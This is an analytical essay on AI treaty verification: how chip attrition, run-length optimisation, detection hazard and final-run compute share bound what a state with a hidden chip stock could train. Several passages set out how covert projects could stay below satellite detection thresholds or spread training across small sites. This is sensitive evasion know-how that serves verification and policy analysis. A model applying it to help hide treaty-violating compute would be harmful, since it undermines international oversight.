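Attrition hardly affects a short run. An annual rate of 20% removes less than 3% of the chip-time in a 100-day run. A five-year project at that rate loses more than a third of its chip-time and ends with 37% of its chips. However long a project runs, each chip delivers at most 1/λ chip-years on average, where λ is the annual attrition rate. That limit is 5 chip-years at a rate of 20% and 11 at 9%.

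A constant failure rate is a simplification. Titan's failures were rare for more than two years and then rose quickly. A hidden stock of one chip model from one production period could have a similar shared defect, so its losses might come all at once. An analyst can test the effect of this by using a low failure rate for the early years and a high one afterwards.

Spares delay the effect of attrition. If operators keep 5% of their working chips in reserve, they can replace every dead chip for about seven months if attrition is 9% a year, or for 20 months if it is 3%. Deducting the spares from N and also applying the full attrition rate from the first day would count part of the loss twice.

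A power shortage delays the effect of attrition for longer. The state in the earlier example had about 92,000 working H100s but only enough power for 58,000. Even if the idle chips aged as fast as the others, the state could keep 58,000 running for about five years at 9% annual attrition, and for more than two years at 20%. Until then, attrition would not reduce its training compute.

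## The longest training run worth doing

Training compute grows with T, the length of the project, so given enough time, a state could in principle reach any total with only a few chips. But chips and training methods keep improving, and a run that starts later can use better ones and may produce a stronger model by the same date. Most published estimates of the longest worthwhile run for commercial developers fall between four months and a year. A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips could gain from much longer runs, especially if a treaty slows research.

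### When to stop waiting and start training

The usual estimate of this limit comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. In their model, a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and needs a finished model by a deadline D. If the developer buys the chips and starts at time S, the run lasts D − S. Compute per dollar grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, so the run delivers

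compute = k × e^(g × S) × (D − S)

where k depends on the budget and on the speed and price of today's chips. A later start means better chips but less time to use them. The rate at which compute changes as S increases is

k × e^(g × S) × (g × (D − S) − 1)

This is zero when D − S = 1/g, so the best run lasts 1/g years. The result doesn't depend on the budget. The deadline matters only if it is less than 1/g years away, in which case the developer should start at once.

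Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that compute per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, which gives g = ln 2 / 2.46 = 0.28 and a best length of 3.6 years. At that rate, a developer who waits a month gets 2.4% more speed for the same money. With five years left, the developer loses 1.7% of the training time by waiting that month, so total compute still increases. With two years left, the developer loses 4.2% and should already have started.

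A run moderately shorter or longer than the best length loses little compute. In this model, a run half as long as the best one delivers 82% as much compute, and a run twice as long delivers 74%.

### Software, budgets and new chips

Better training methods are another reason to wait, since they get more out of the same compute. Sevilla and colleagues used a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.54. Developers' budgets were also growing, at a rate of 1.03. Exponential growth rates add when the quantities multiply. With all three sources of progress, g is therefore 0.28 + 0.54 + 1.03 = 1.85, and the best run lasts six and a half months.

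| What improves over time | New chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, software and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

The last two rows are for a developer who can add chips during training. Such a developer can spend each year's money as it arrives, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay. Without software progress, the best training length goes back to 3.6 years.

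Sevilla and colleagues added the case in the last row in May 2026. It assumes that the developer can add chips but must keep the training method chosen at the start. With growth rates g_H for hardware, g_S for software and g_I for budgets, the best length L solves

(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I / (g_I + g_H)²) × (e^((g_I + g_H) × L) − 1) = 1

At L = 0.85 years (10.2 months), the two terms on the left are about 0.34 and 0.66. With hardware and software alone, the run is 1.2 years. Budget growth shortens it here because it adds many chips late in the run, and those chips have to use an outdated method.

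### Estimates with newer growth rates

Epoch AI later updated the calculation with threefold yearly progress in software and 1.35-fold progress in hardware:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% range is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because software progress could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI left out budgets, reasoning that developers can add chips during a run.

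Rahman instead includes all the growth in spending. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.37 a year, software improves by a factor of 3, and spending on frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5, the best length is only 4.5 months. Using the same growth rates in the equation from May 2026 gives 6.3 months. This is probably the best of the three figures for a company that keeps adding chips but can't change its training method partway through a run.

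Software progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the prediction error of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, finds that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If software now improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's calculation would put the longest training run worth doing at 4.6 months.

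The data do not establish such a rate, because prediction error also falls when a developer uses more compute. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that had built up in the meantime. If so, most of the jump is progress that had been delayed.

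### How long real runs last

Actual runs are shorter than these limits. The table gives some training times collected by Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
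| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Epoch AI found from 38 models that frontier runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It projected that they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. But the largest models in the table, from GPT-4 to Grok 3, all took about three months, so most of the growth seems to have come before 2023. gw reports outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs in 2026. If 8.6 months is the best length, a three-month run gets about two thirds of the possible benefit.

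Student research done with Epoch AI in 2023 tested the theory on 95 past runs of known length. The longest took six months, which is within every version of the limit at the time except the shortest, 5.4 months. Epoch AI's table now includes two longer runs, OpenAI Five at 296 days and DreamerV3 at 272 days, both of which trained game-playing systems. They slightly exceed 8.6 months but are within Epoch AI's range.

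The test gave much less support to the theory's account of how developers decide. The average run used a chip model that was 2.5 years old and offered about half as much compute per dollar as the best available. Longer runs got far more compute per dollar, so many developers could have gained by training longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and others did not plan around future chips because progress was too hard to predict. New chips come out only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. The theory also does not account for a company's option to use its chips for something else once the run ends.

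Sevilla replied that the argument still sets a believable upper limit of about a year, as long as progress continues at its recent pace. He agreed that it does not describe how developers choose how long to train. He thinks they mostly weigh the gains from training longer against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A secret project has no product to release, so its training runs could come much closer to the theoretical limit than companies' runs do.

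### A sealed stock of chips

A state that has hidden a fixed stock of chips gains no speed by waiting, because it will have the same chips next year. If it cannot bring in new ones unnoticed, hardware progress and budgets drop out of g. Only software progress remains, and the best run lasts 1/g_S:

- If methods improve threefold a year, 1 / ln 3 = 0.91 years, or 11 months.
- If they improve 1.5-fold a year, 1 / ln 1.5 = 2.5 years.

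The next table applies this to 10,000 H100s and a deadline five years away, assuming 30% utilization, 90% availability and no chip losses. The last two columns show the compute the state would need to train an equally good model with today's methods.

| Length of the run | Compute performed (FLOP) | Equivalent at 1.5× a year | Equivalent at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |
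| 4 years | 3.4 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 3 years | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 2 years | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^27 |
| 1 year | 8.4 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| 6 months | 4.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^27 |

The length of the run matters much less when progress is slow. Training for the whole five years then loses about a quarter of the benefit of the best run, compared with more than 90% when progress is fast.

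The second column is the one to compare with a treaty limit in FLOP, and it always rises with the length of the run. An analyst checking whether a project could cross such a limit should therefore not cap T at 1/g. The cap is useful for judging how capable the state's best model could be by a given date.

Before the best starting date, a state would still use its chips, perhaps to test methods or train smaller models. Waiting therefore wastes less computing time than in the model, so the best final run is somewhat shorter. Attrition makes it longer, because chips that fail during the wait never contribute to the final run. If idle chips fail as often as busy ones, losing 9% of chips a year lengthens the best run from 2.5 to 2.8 years.

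### Rahman's two-year limit

Rahman uses the same model to set a time limit for a developer that evades a treaty. The growth rates are 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment:

1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or 740 days

Rahman chose these rates after corresponding with Scher and colleagues about their draft treaty. The draft is meant to stop progress in hardware and algorithms completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. If progress did stop, g would be zero and the model would set no limit on the length of a training run.

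Software accounts for more than 80% of the combined rate of hardware and software progress, so the 740-day limit depends mostly on the assumed rate of software progress. If software improved by 25% a year, the limit would be 3.2 years, and if it doubled every year, 1.3 years. Rahman also assumes that the developer can buy better hardware later. A sealed stock can't be upgraded, so the same software rate gives a limit of about 900 days.

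Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to attempt runs up to this limit, although a longer run gives inspectors more time to discover it. A project could finish sooner with more chips, but the extra sites and spending would make the project easier to notice. In Rahman's scenarios, even a six-month run would cross the relevant thresholds by a wide margin.

### How fast software improves

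*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, disputes the threefold yearly rate. It argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, and the essay argues that Epoch AI's method counts this growth as new progress. The essay's author claims no expertise in training language models. The 30% also leaves out gains from better training data. If that 30% were the only progress, the best run on a sealed stock would last 3.8 years.

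An experiment that includes improvements in data gives a rate between the two. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the open training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and the best run on a sealed stock would last 19 months.

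This rate is especially relevant to a secret project because all the recipes and datasets were public. But Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and progress may have been faster in large models.

Improvement can also come in large jumps. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. The comparison uses prediction error on held-out text and code, and Magic gave less priority to subjects such as local news. A state that had trained for a year with DeepSeek's method could repeat that work in about a week with a method 50 times as efficient.

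### Changing methods during a run

The calculations for a sealed stock assume that the method stays fixed from the first day, but operators can adopt some improvements midway. They can switch to better data for the remaining tokens and use faster software to raise utilization without changing the model. A new network architecture is harder to adopt because the parameters already trained may not fit it. Operators can apply new post-training methods once pretraining is over.

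If a share q of software progress (measured by its growth rate) can enter a run that is already under way, the best length becomes

ln(1 / (1 − q)) / (q × g_S)

With q = 0.5, the best run is 39% longer. It lasts 15 months instead of 11 if methods improve threefold a year, and 3.4 years instead of 2.5 if they improve 1.5-fold. Patel and Han found that data supplied about two thirds of the growth rate. If operators could adopt all the progress from data midway through a run, the best length would rise from 19 months to 2.6 years. This is optimistic, since a model given new data midway may benefit less than one trained on it from the beginning.

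The state can also start a run at once and abandon it for a new one when a much better method appears. It loses little by doing so if its chips would otherwise stand idle. The early run would still give its engineers practice and could leave a usable model. An analyst who learns that a project has been training for two years therefore cannot assume that all the project's chip-time went into the current model.

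### Access to outside research

How quickly a secret project's methods improve depends partly on what it can learn from others. It can use published recipes and datasets freely, but leading developers keep much of their knowledge private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Magic describes its improvements only in general terms, as tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. A secret project would have to rediscover such methods unless it stole them.

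A treaty would make outside research less useful to a secret project even if researchers kept publishing. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small models but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method that saves only 10% at 10^20 FLOP might make training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Researchers who obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could overlook or underestimate such a method. Conversely, Magic found that many ideas that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. A secret project planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have to test outside ideas at larger scales itself, which would take chip-time away from the final model.

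If the project had few researchers and learned little from outside, its methods might improve by only 25% a year. The best run on a sealed stock would then last about four and a half years, and hardware failures or discovery could easily end it before better methods made it obsolete.

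## How detection risk limits the length of a run

A longer run gives outsiders more time to discover it. If methods improve 1.5-fold a year and the state loses everything it has trained when the run is discovered, attrition and a moderate risk of discovery shorten the best run length on a sealed stock of chips from two and a half years to about a year and a half. The risk of discovery is the least certain input, because there is very little evidence on how quickly outsiders would find such a project.

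### From a yearly rate to a chance of survival

The detection hazard h is the yearly rate at which outsiders discover a project that is still secret. If h is constant, the project stays secret for L years with probability e^(−hL).

| Hazard (h) | Still secret after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 67% | 37% |
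| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |

The rate h differs from the yearly probability of discovery. At h = 0.2, the chance of discovery in the first year is 18%, and at h = 1 it is 63%, not 100%. The average time to discovery is 1/h, or five years at h = 0.2, but half of all such projects would be discovered within three and a half years.

### The best length if discovery forfeits everything

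Suppose a state has a fixed stock of chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date. It starts a run L years before that date and loses everything if someone discovers the run. The value of the run is then proportional to three factors:

- e^(−gL), because the training method is L years old at the end, where g is the yearly rate of software progress
- e^(−hL), the chance of finishing undiscovered
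- (1 − e^(−λL))/λ, the chip-years that each original chip delivers at an attrition rate of λ

Multiplied together, these give

value ∝ e^(−(g + h)L) × (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

Extending the run increases the last factor, at a relative rate of λ/(e^(λL) − 1), which falls as the run gets longer. The other two factors shrink at a combined rate of g + h. The value is highest when the two rates are equal, so the best length is

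L = ln(1 + λ/(g + h)) / λ

This simple model is unpublished, and nobody has tested it on real projects. If no chips fail, it reduces to 1/(g + h), and if there is also no detection risk, it reduces to the familiar 1/g.

For a worked case, take g = 0.405 (methods improve 1.5-fold a year), h = 0.2 and λ = 0.09:

ln(1 + 0.09/0.605) / 0.09 ≈ 1.5 years

The project has a 73% chance of finishing such a run. With 10,000 H100s at 30% utilization and 90% availability, the run would deliver 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

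The next table keeps λ at 0.09 and varies the other two rates.

| Hazard (h) | No software progress | Methods improve 1.5× a year | Methods improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 2.2 years | 0.87 years |
| 0.05 | 11 years | 2.0 years | 0.84 years |
| 0.2 | 4.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.74 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.61 years |
| 1 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.47 years |

Detection risk hardly affects the length of a run when methods improve quickly, because the state would choose a short run anyway. If a treaty stopped research, the risk of detection would become the main reason to avoid a run lasting many years.

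In the worked case, a one-year run has 92% of the value of the best run, a two-year run 96% and a five-year run 35%. An analyst therefore can't tell from a one- or two-year run how likely the state thought discovery was.

The model estimates how good an AI system the state can expect to train. The state's chance of breaking a treaty limit before anyone notices is a separate and less reassuring matter. The 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days and 10^25 in 43 days. At h = 0.2, the chances of discovery in those times are 0.2% and 2%, respectively. Reaching 10^26 would take 15 months, with a 22% chance of discovery. To enforce a low limit, a verifier has to find the chips before the run starts.

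An analyst should also not multiply C by the chance of survival to estimate what an undiscovered project can do, because the outcome is all or nothing. A project with an even chance of discovery either finishes training its AI model or, under the assumptions used here, ends up with nothing.

### If the assumptions change

The state may keep some of the value of its training after discovery, because the project saves checkpoints and inspectors who seize the chips may not find every copy. In the worked case, the best run lengthens from 1.5 years to 1.7 if the state keeps half the value of the training done so far, and to 1.9 if it keeps all of it. That is still shorter than the 2.2 years without detection risk, because discovery also ends the training.

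Diminishing returns, by contrast, shorten the best run. The model treats twice the compute as twice as valuable. If value grows only with the square root of compute, extra months of training add less value but carry the same risk of detection. This has the same effect as doubling h, and the best length falls to 1.2 years. But a state that needs a certain minimum capability would accept a longer run, because stopping early would leave it with nothing useful.

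The hazard will probably also change over time. It could be high while the state gathers chips and prepares sites, fall once the project has settled down, and rise again if verifiers get better tools. *Plan A*, a list of research questions from the AI Futures Project, recommends work on lie detectors and on AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. The decision to continue depends on the hazard from that point on. If h is 0.5 in the first year and 0.1 afterwards, the best length is 1.8 years, the same as if h had been 0.1 throughout, although far fewer projects survive.

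Even if the hazard is constant, an analyst who does not know its value should average the chances of staying secret under each possible value, not the hazards themselves. If h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5, the chance of staying secret for five years is the average of 78% and 8%, or 43%. Using the average hazard of 0.275 would give only 25%. After two years without discovery, the probability that h is 0.05 rises from 50% to 71%. A project that has already stayed secret for a long time is therefore likely to be hard to find.

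Inspectors can also discover chips in storage, by finding the warehouse or noticing a gap in sales records, so only the extra risk from running the chips counts against a longer run. If the hazard is 0.1 per year in storage and 0.2 per year in operation, the best run is 1.8 years, and the state has a 51% chance of keeping the chips secret until a deadline five years away. If stored chips are as likely to be detected as running ones, the risk of detection gives the state no reason to delay the run, and the best run is 2.2 years.

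The risk of detection begins even earlier, when the state acquires the chips. The alleged diversions that Epoch AI lists add up to more than 40% of its median estimate for chips smuggled into China. But much of the evidence for these diversions became public only after the chips had moved, and evidence that chips are missing doesn't necessarily reveal where they are.

### What satellites can find

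The best evidence on detection concerns the size of a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can fairly reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100e. They rely on a classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

The difference is mainly due to cooling. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

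| Site size | Approximate power | Visible signs | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the size of the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Equipment similar to that of other commercial buildings | no separate estimate |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | No distinctive cooling equipment | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column are estimates by Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. The first is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Electricity records, like satellite images, are less useful for finding small sites. A constant 10 MW load stands out, though some factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a 100-H100e site. Checking electricity records also requires utilities to cooperate, whereas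 a state can use satellites without permission.

A site too small to recognize in satellite images can still be large enough for a training run that would violate a strict treaty. At 30% utilization and 90% availability, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 43 days. A developer could also train one model across several such sites.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single study that included few small sites, so it may not be a firm boundary. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also caution that the figure assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, they think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

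Recognizing a data center is easier than finding it. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI expects to miss some sites because no news report or database mentions them, and notes that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute. Once Epoch AI has a location, it can see cooling equipment, generators, substations and construction in satellite images. Epoch AI notes that data centers come online in stages over months or years, so analysts have several chances to notice a new site.

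None of this gives a value for h directly. A search that finds 20% of hidden sites each year would correspond to h = 0.22 if each search were independent of the others. But a site that escapes one search because it looks ordinary will probably escape the same search next year. Repeating one method therefore raises the chance of detection less than combining several methods that depend on different evidence.

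### Staff, money and inspections

People can reveal a project that could not be identified from satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, with satellite images only as a supplement. Three layers use devices in or attached to AI chips, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three matter most for a hidden stock, because inspectors will not have attached devices to chips they have never seen.

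It is unclear how well the human layers would work. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well those people can lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that both will be effective. It also recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, its proposals include financial intelligence, which means looking for suspicious payments. Purchases of chips, power equipment and buildings leave financial records that may exist before training begins.

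The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know about a project and with the importance of what they know. In the simplest model, each person independently has the same small chance of exposing the project. If that chance is 1 in 2,500 per year, 500 people add 0.2 to h and 1,000 people add 0.4. Real staff do not act independently, since a loyal, closely supervised group may keep a secret for years and one scandal may prompt several people to talk.

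Inspections connect these sources of evidence. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives tips from national intelligence agencies and can then ask to visit a suspect site. An AI agreement could work the same way, but a tip raises h only as far as inspectors can act on it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that some agreements make such visits much easier than others.

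### How long secret nuclear sites lasted

Secret nuclear programs are the closest historical comparison. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes how the United States discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in late 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly decided to begin a national program. At h = 0.2, the average time to discovery would be five years. But the Dimona site itself was secret for less time, because the five years are counted from the decision rather than from the site's construction.

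A single case also gives a very imprecise estimate of a rate. If the only evidence were one program discovered after exactly five years, a 95% confidence interval for h would run from about 0.005 to 0.74, even if nuclear and AI projects were equally easy to find.

Other cases show that inspections can miss secret sites. Baker reports that IAEA inspections did not reveal the secret nuclear facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built under the agency's older inspection agreements, which concentrated on declared sites. Outsiders discovered these programs, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. In Syria, the IAEA did not conclude that a building had very likely been a reactor until several years after Israel bombed it.

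The agency's stronger agreements, in use since the late 1990s, have no known major failure, but they have had few tests, because no state is known to have built or run a secret plant for nuclear fuel under one. Inspectors did find undeclared nuclear activity in Iran by sampling three sites, at least some of them after tips from other states, but Baker could not establish how long the activity had gone unnoticed. Even routine doubts can take a long time to resolve. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared material or activities.

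Other accounts also give intelligence much of the credit. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, told MIT News that the most powerful insights into Iran's program had come from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. Intelligence can also raise false alarms. Ifri, a French research institute, notes that US intelligence misjudged the state of Iraq's weapons programs before 2003. After such a mistake, governments may demand stronger proof before they act, which gives a real violator more time.

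The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nuclear material is rare and gives off radiation, while AI chips are common commercial products. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, may be a closer match. Secret centrifuge programs are enormously difficult to detect, according to a study summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative and based partly on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. Training can also finish much sooner than a weapons program, so the same yearly chance of detection would stop fewer projects. And the historical record leaves out undiscovered programs, which makes discovery look faster and more certain than it was.

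Forecasts don't supply a value for h either. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to do so, at about 20%. This is the personal estimate of one co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario, and it combines the chances that a state tries, stays hidden and progresses fast enough. *Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

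A reasonable central value for h is 0.2, with 0.05 and 0.5 as low and high values. These are judgments, and the right value depends on the agreement. A state with one large site and intrusive inspections could face a hazard above 0.5. A verifier who wants an upper bound on training compute should set h to zero.

### More chips or more time

A state can get the same amount of compute in less time by using more chips. This shortens its exposure but usually requires more sites, staff and power, all of which raise h. Whether the total risk of detection falls depends on how quickly h rises with the size of the project.

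The table shows this for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization and 90% availability, with no attrition. In both cases, h is 0.2 for 10,000 chips. Of this, 0.05 is fixed, and the other 0.15 grows in proportion to the number of chips in one case and to the square of that number in the other.

| H100s | Length of the run | Chance of discovery, proportional | Chance of discovery, square |
|---|---|---|---|
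| 5,000 | 28 months | 26% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 21% | 21% |
| 20,000 | 7 months | 19% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 3 months | 17% | 59% |

If the hazard rises in proportion to the number of chips, a larger project is slightly less likely to be detected because it is exposed to the fixed part of the risk for less time. If the hazard rises with the square of the number of chips, a larger project is much more likely to be detected. A steep rise is plausible where growth makes a site large enough for satellites to recognize, or brings in many people who were not carefully chosen. The table leaves out the time needed to gather chips and prepare sites, which is probably longer for a large project and could cancel its advantage.

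Running fewer chips for longer also slows research, because a developer needs compute for research as well as for the training run. *Plan A* gives a best guess that ten times less compute would make AI progress six times slower once AI systems do much of the research, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Work that takes one year would then take six, and at a detection hazard of h = 0.2 per year, the chance of staying secret would fall from 82% to 30%. The smaller project would be more likely to stay secret only if its hazard were below about 0.03 per year, a sixth of the larger project's.

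## The share of compute that goes into a single model

The last factor in the formula is f, the final-run share. Developers use only part of their chip-time to train the model they release. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs, synthetic data, testing and other models. At three AI companies with usable figures, the final runs of all released models combined took 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. A secret project could put a much larger share of its chip-time into a single model, so f is one of the least certain factors in the estimate.

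### What else takes up chip-time

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to compare architectures, data and learning rates, then repeat the promising tests at larger scales. Some large runs fail, and others produce models that developers never release. Developers also need chips to generate synthetic training data, evaluate new models and run the models that help staff write code.

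*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a breakdown of their compute, for example every two weeks. In one invented example, 64% goes to research and development (R&D) that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. The R&D category would combine final runs with experiments, so these disclosures would not reveal f. The idle category covers spare chips and downtime, which the formula already deducts through N and a.

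The formula multiplies all of the project's chip-time by u, the utilization of the final run, so f must be the final run's share of chip-time, not of FLOP. Suppose the final run takes 10% of the chip-time at 30% utilization, and everything else runs at 15%. The final run then accounts for 18% of the FLOP, and an analyst who set f to 0.18 instead of 0.10 would overestimate the model's compute by about 80%.

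T and f must also cover the same period. If a project has 10,000 H100s for two years and trains its model on 8,000 of them for nine months, f is 0.30 (0.8 × 9/24) when T is two years and 0.8 when T is nine months. Both versions give the same compute, but combining a T of nine months with an f of 0.30 would deduct the other 15 months twice.

### What AI companies spend on final runs

In the best-known breakdown, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The figures came from investor documents that journalists saw, and included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research.

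Epoch AI then estimated what the final runs of OpenAI's released models would have cost at cloud prices. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, or 8% of R&D compute spending.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the analysis to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

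| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Spending on rented chips is a fairly good measure of chip-time, so these shares suit the formula better than shares of FLOP would. But each share covers several models, and f is the share for one. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost an estimated $5 million to $51 million. The median estimate, $18 million, is about 13% of the company's R&D compute spending. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs from 22.6% to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on those models.

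The share can fall as a company grows. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, GPT-5's final run probably accounted for less than 5% of projected 2025 spending.

Compute budgets have since grown well beyond those in the breakdowns above. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024. The breakdowns may still be relevant to a hidden project, which would also be small by current standards.

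An analyst who starts from a company's whole stock of chips also has to deduct the chips used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from second-hand reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A secret project has no public customers, so R&D spending is the better basis for comparison.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3's cost

DeepSeek's report on V3 put the cost of training at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Press coverage in January 2025 still often treated it as the cost of developing the model and contrasted it with the billions that American companies were spending.

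SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is almost 300 times the reported training cost, but the training cost is the rent for 2,048 chips for less than two months, while the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of a fleet that would work for years and that DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund.

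Chip-hours allow a fairer comparison. If DeepSeek had used only 10,000 H800s for a year, training V3 would have taken about 3% of the available chip-hours, or 0.6% if it had used 50,000. The true share is uncertain because SemiAnalysis's count is an estimate, some of the chips probably arrived late, and some of them served users. Still, both sides of the dispute could be right, because the final run was cheap and the programme behind it was many times larger.

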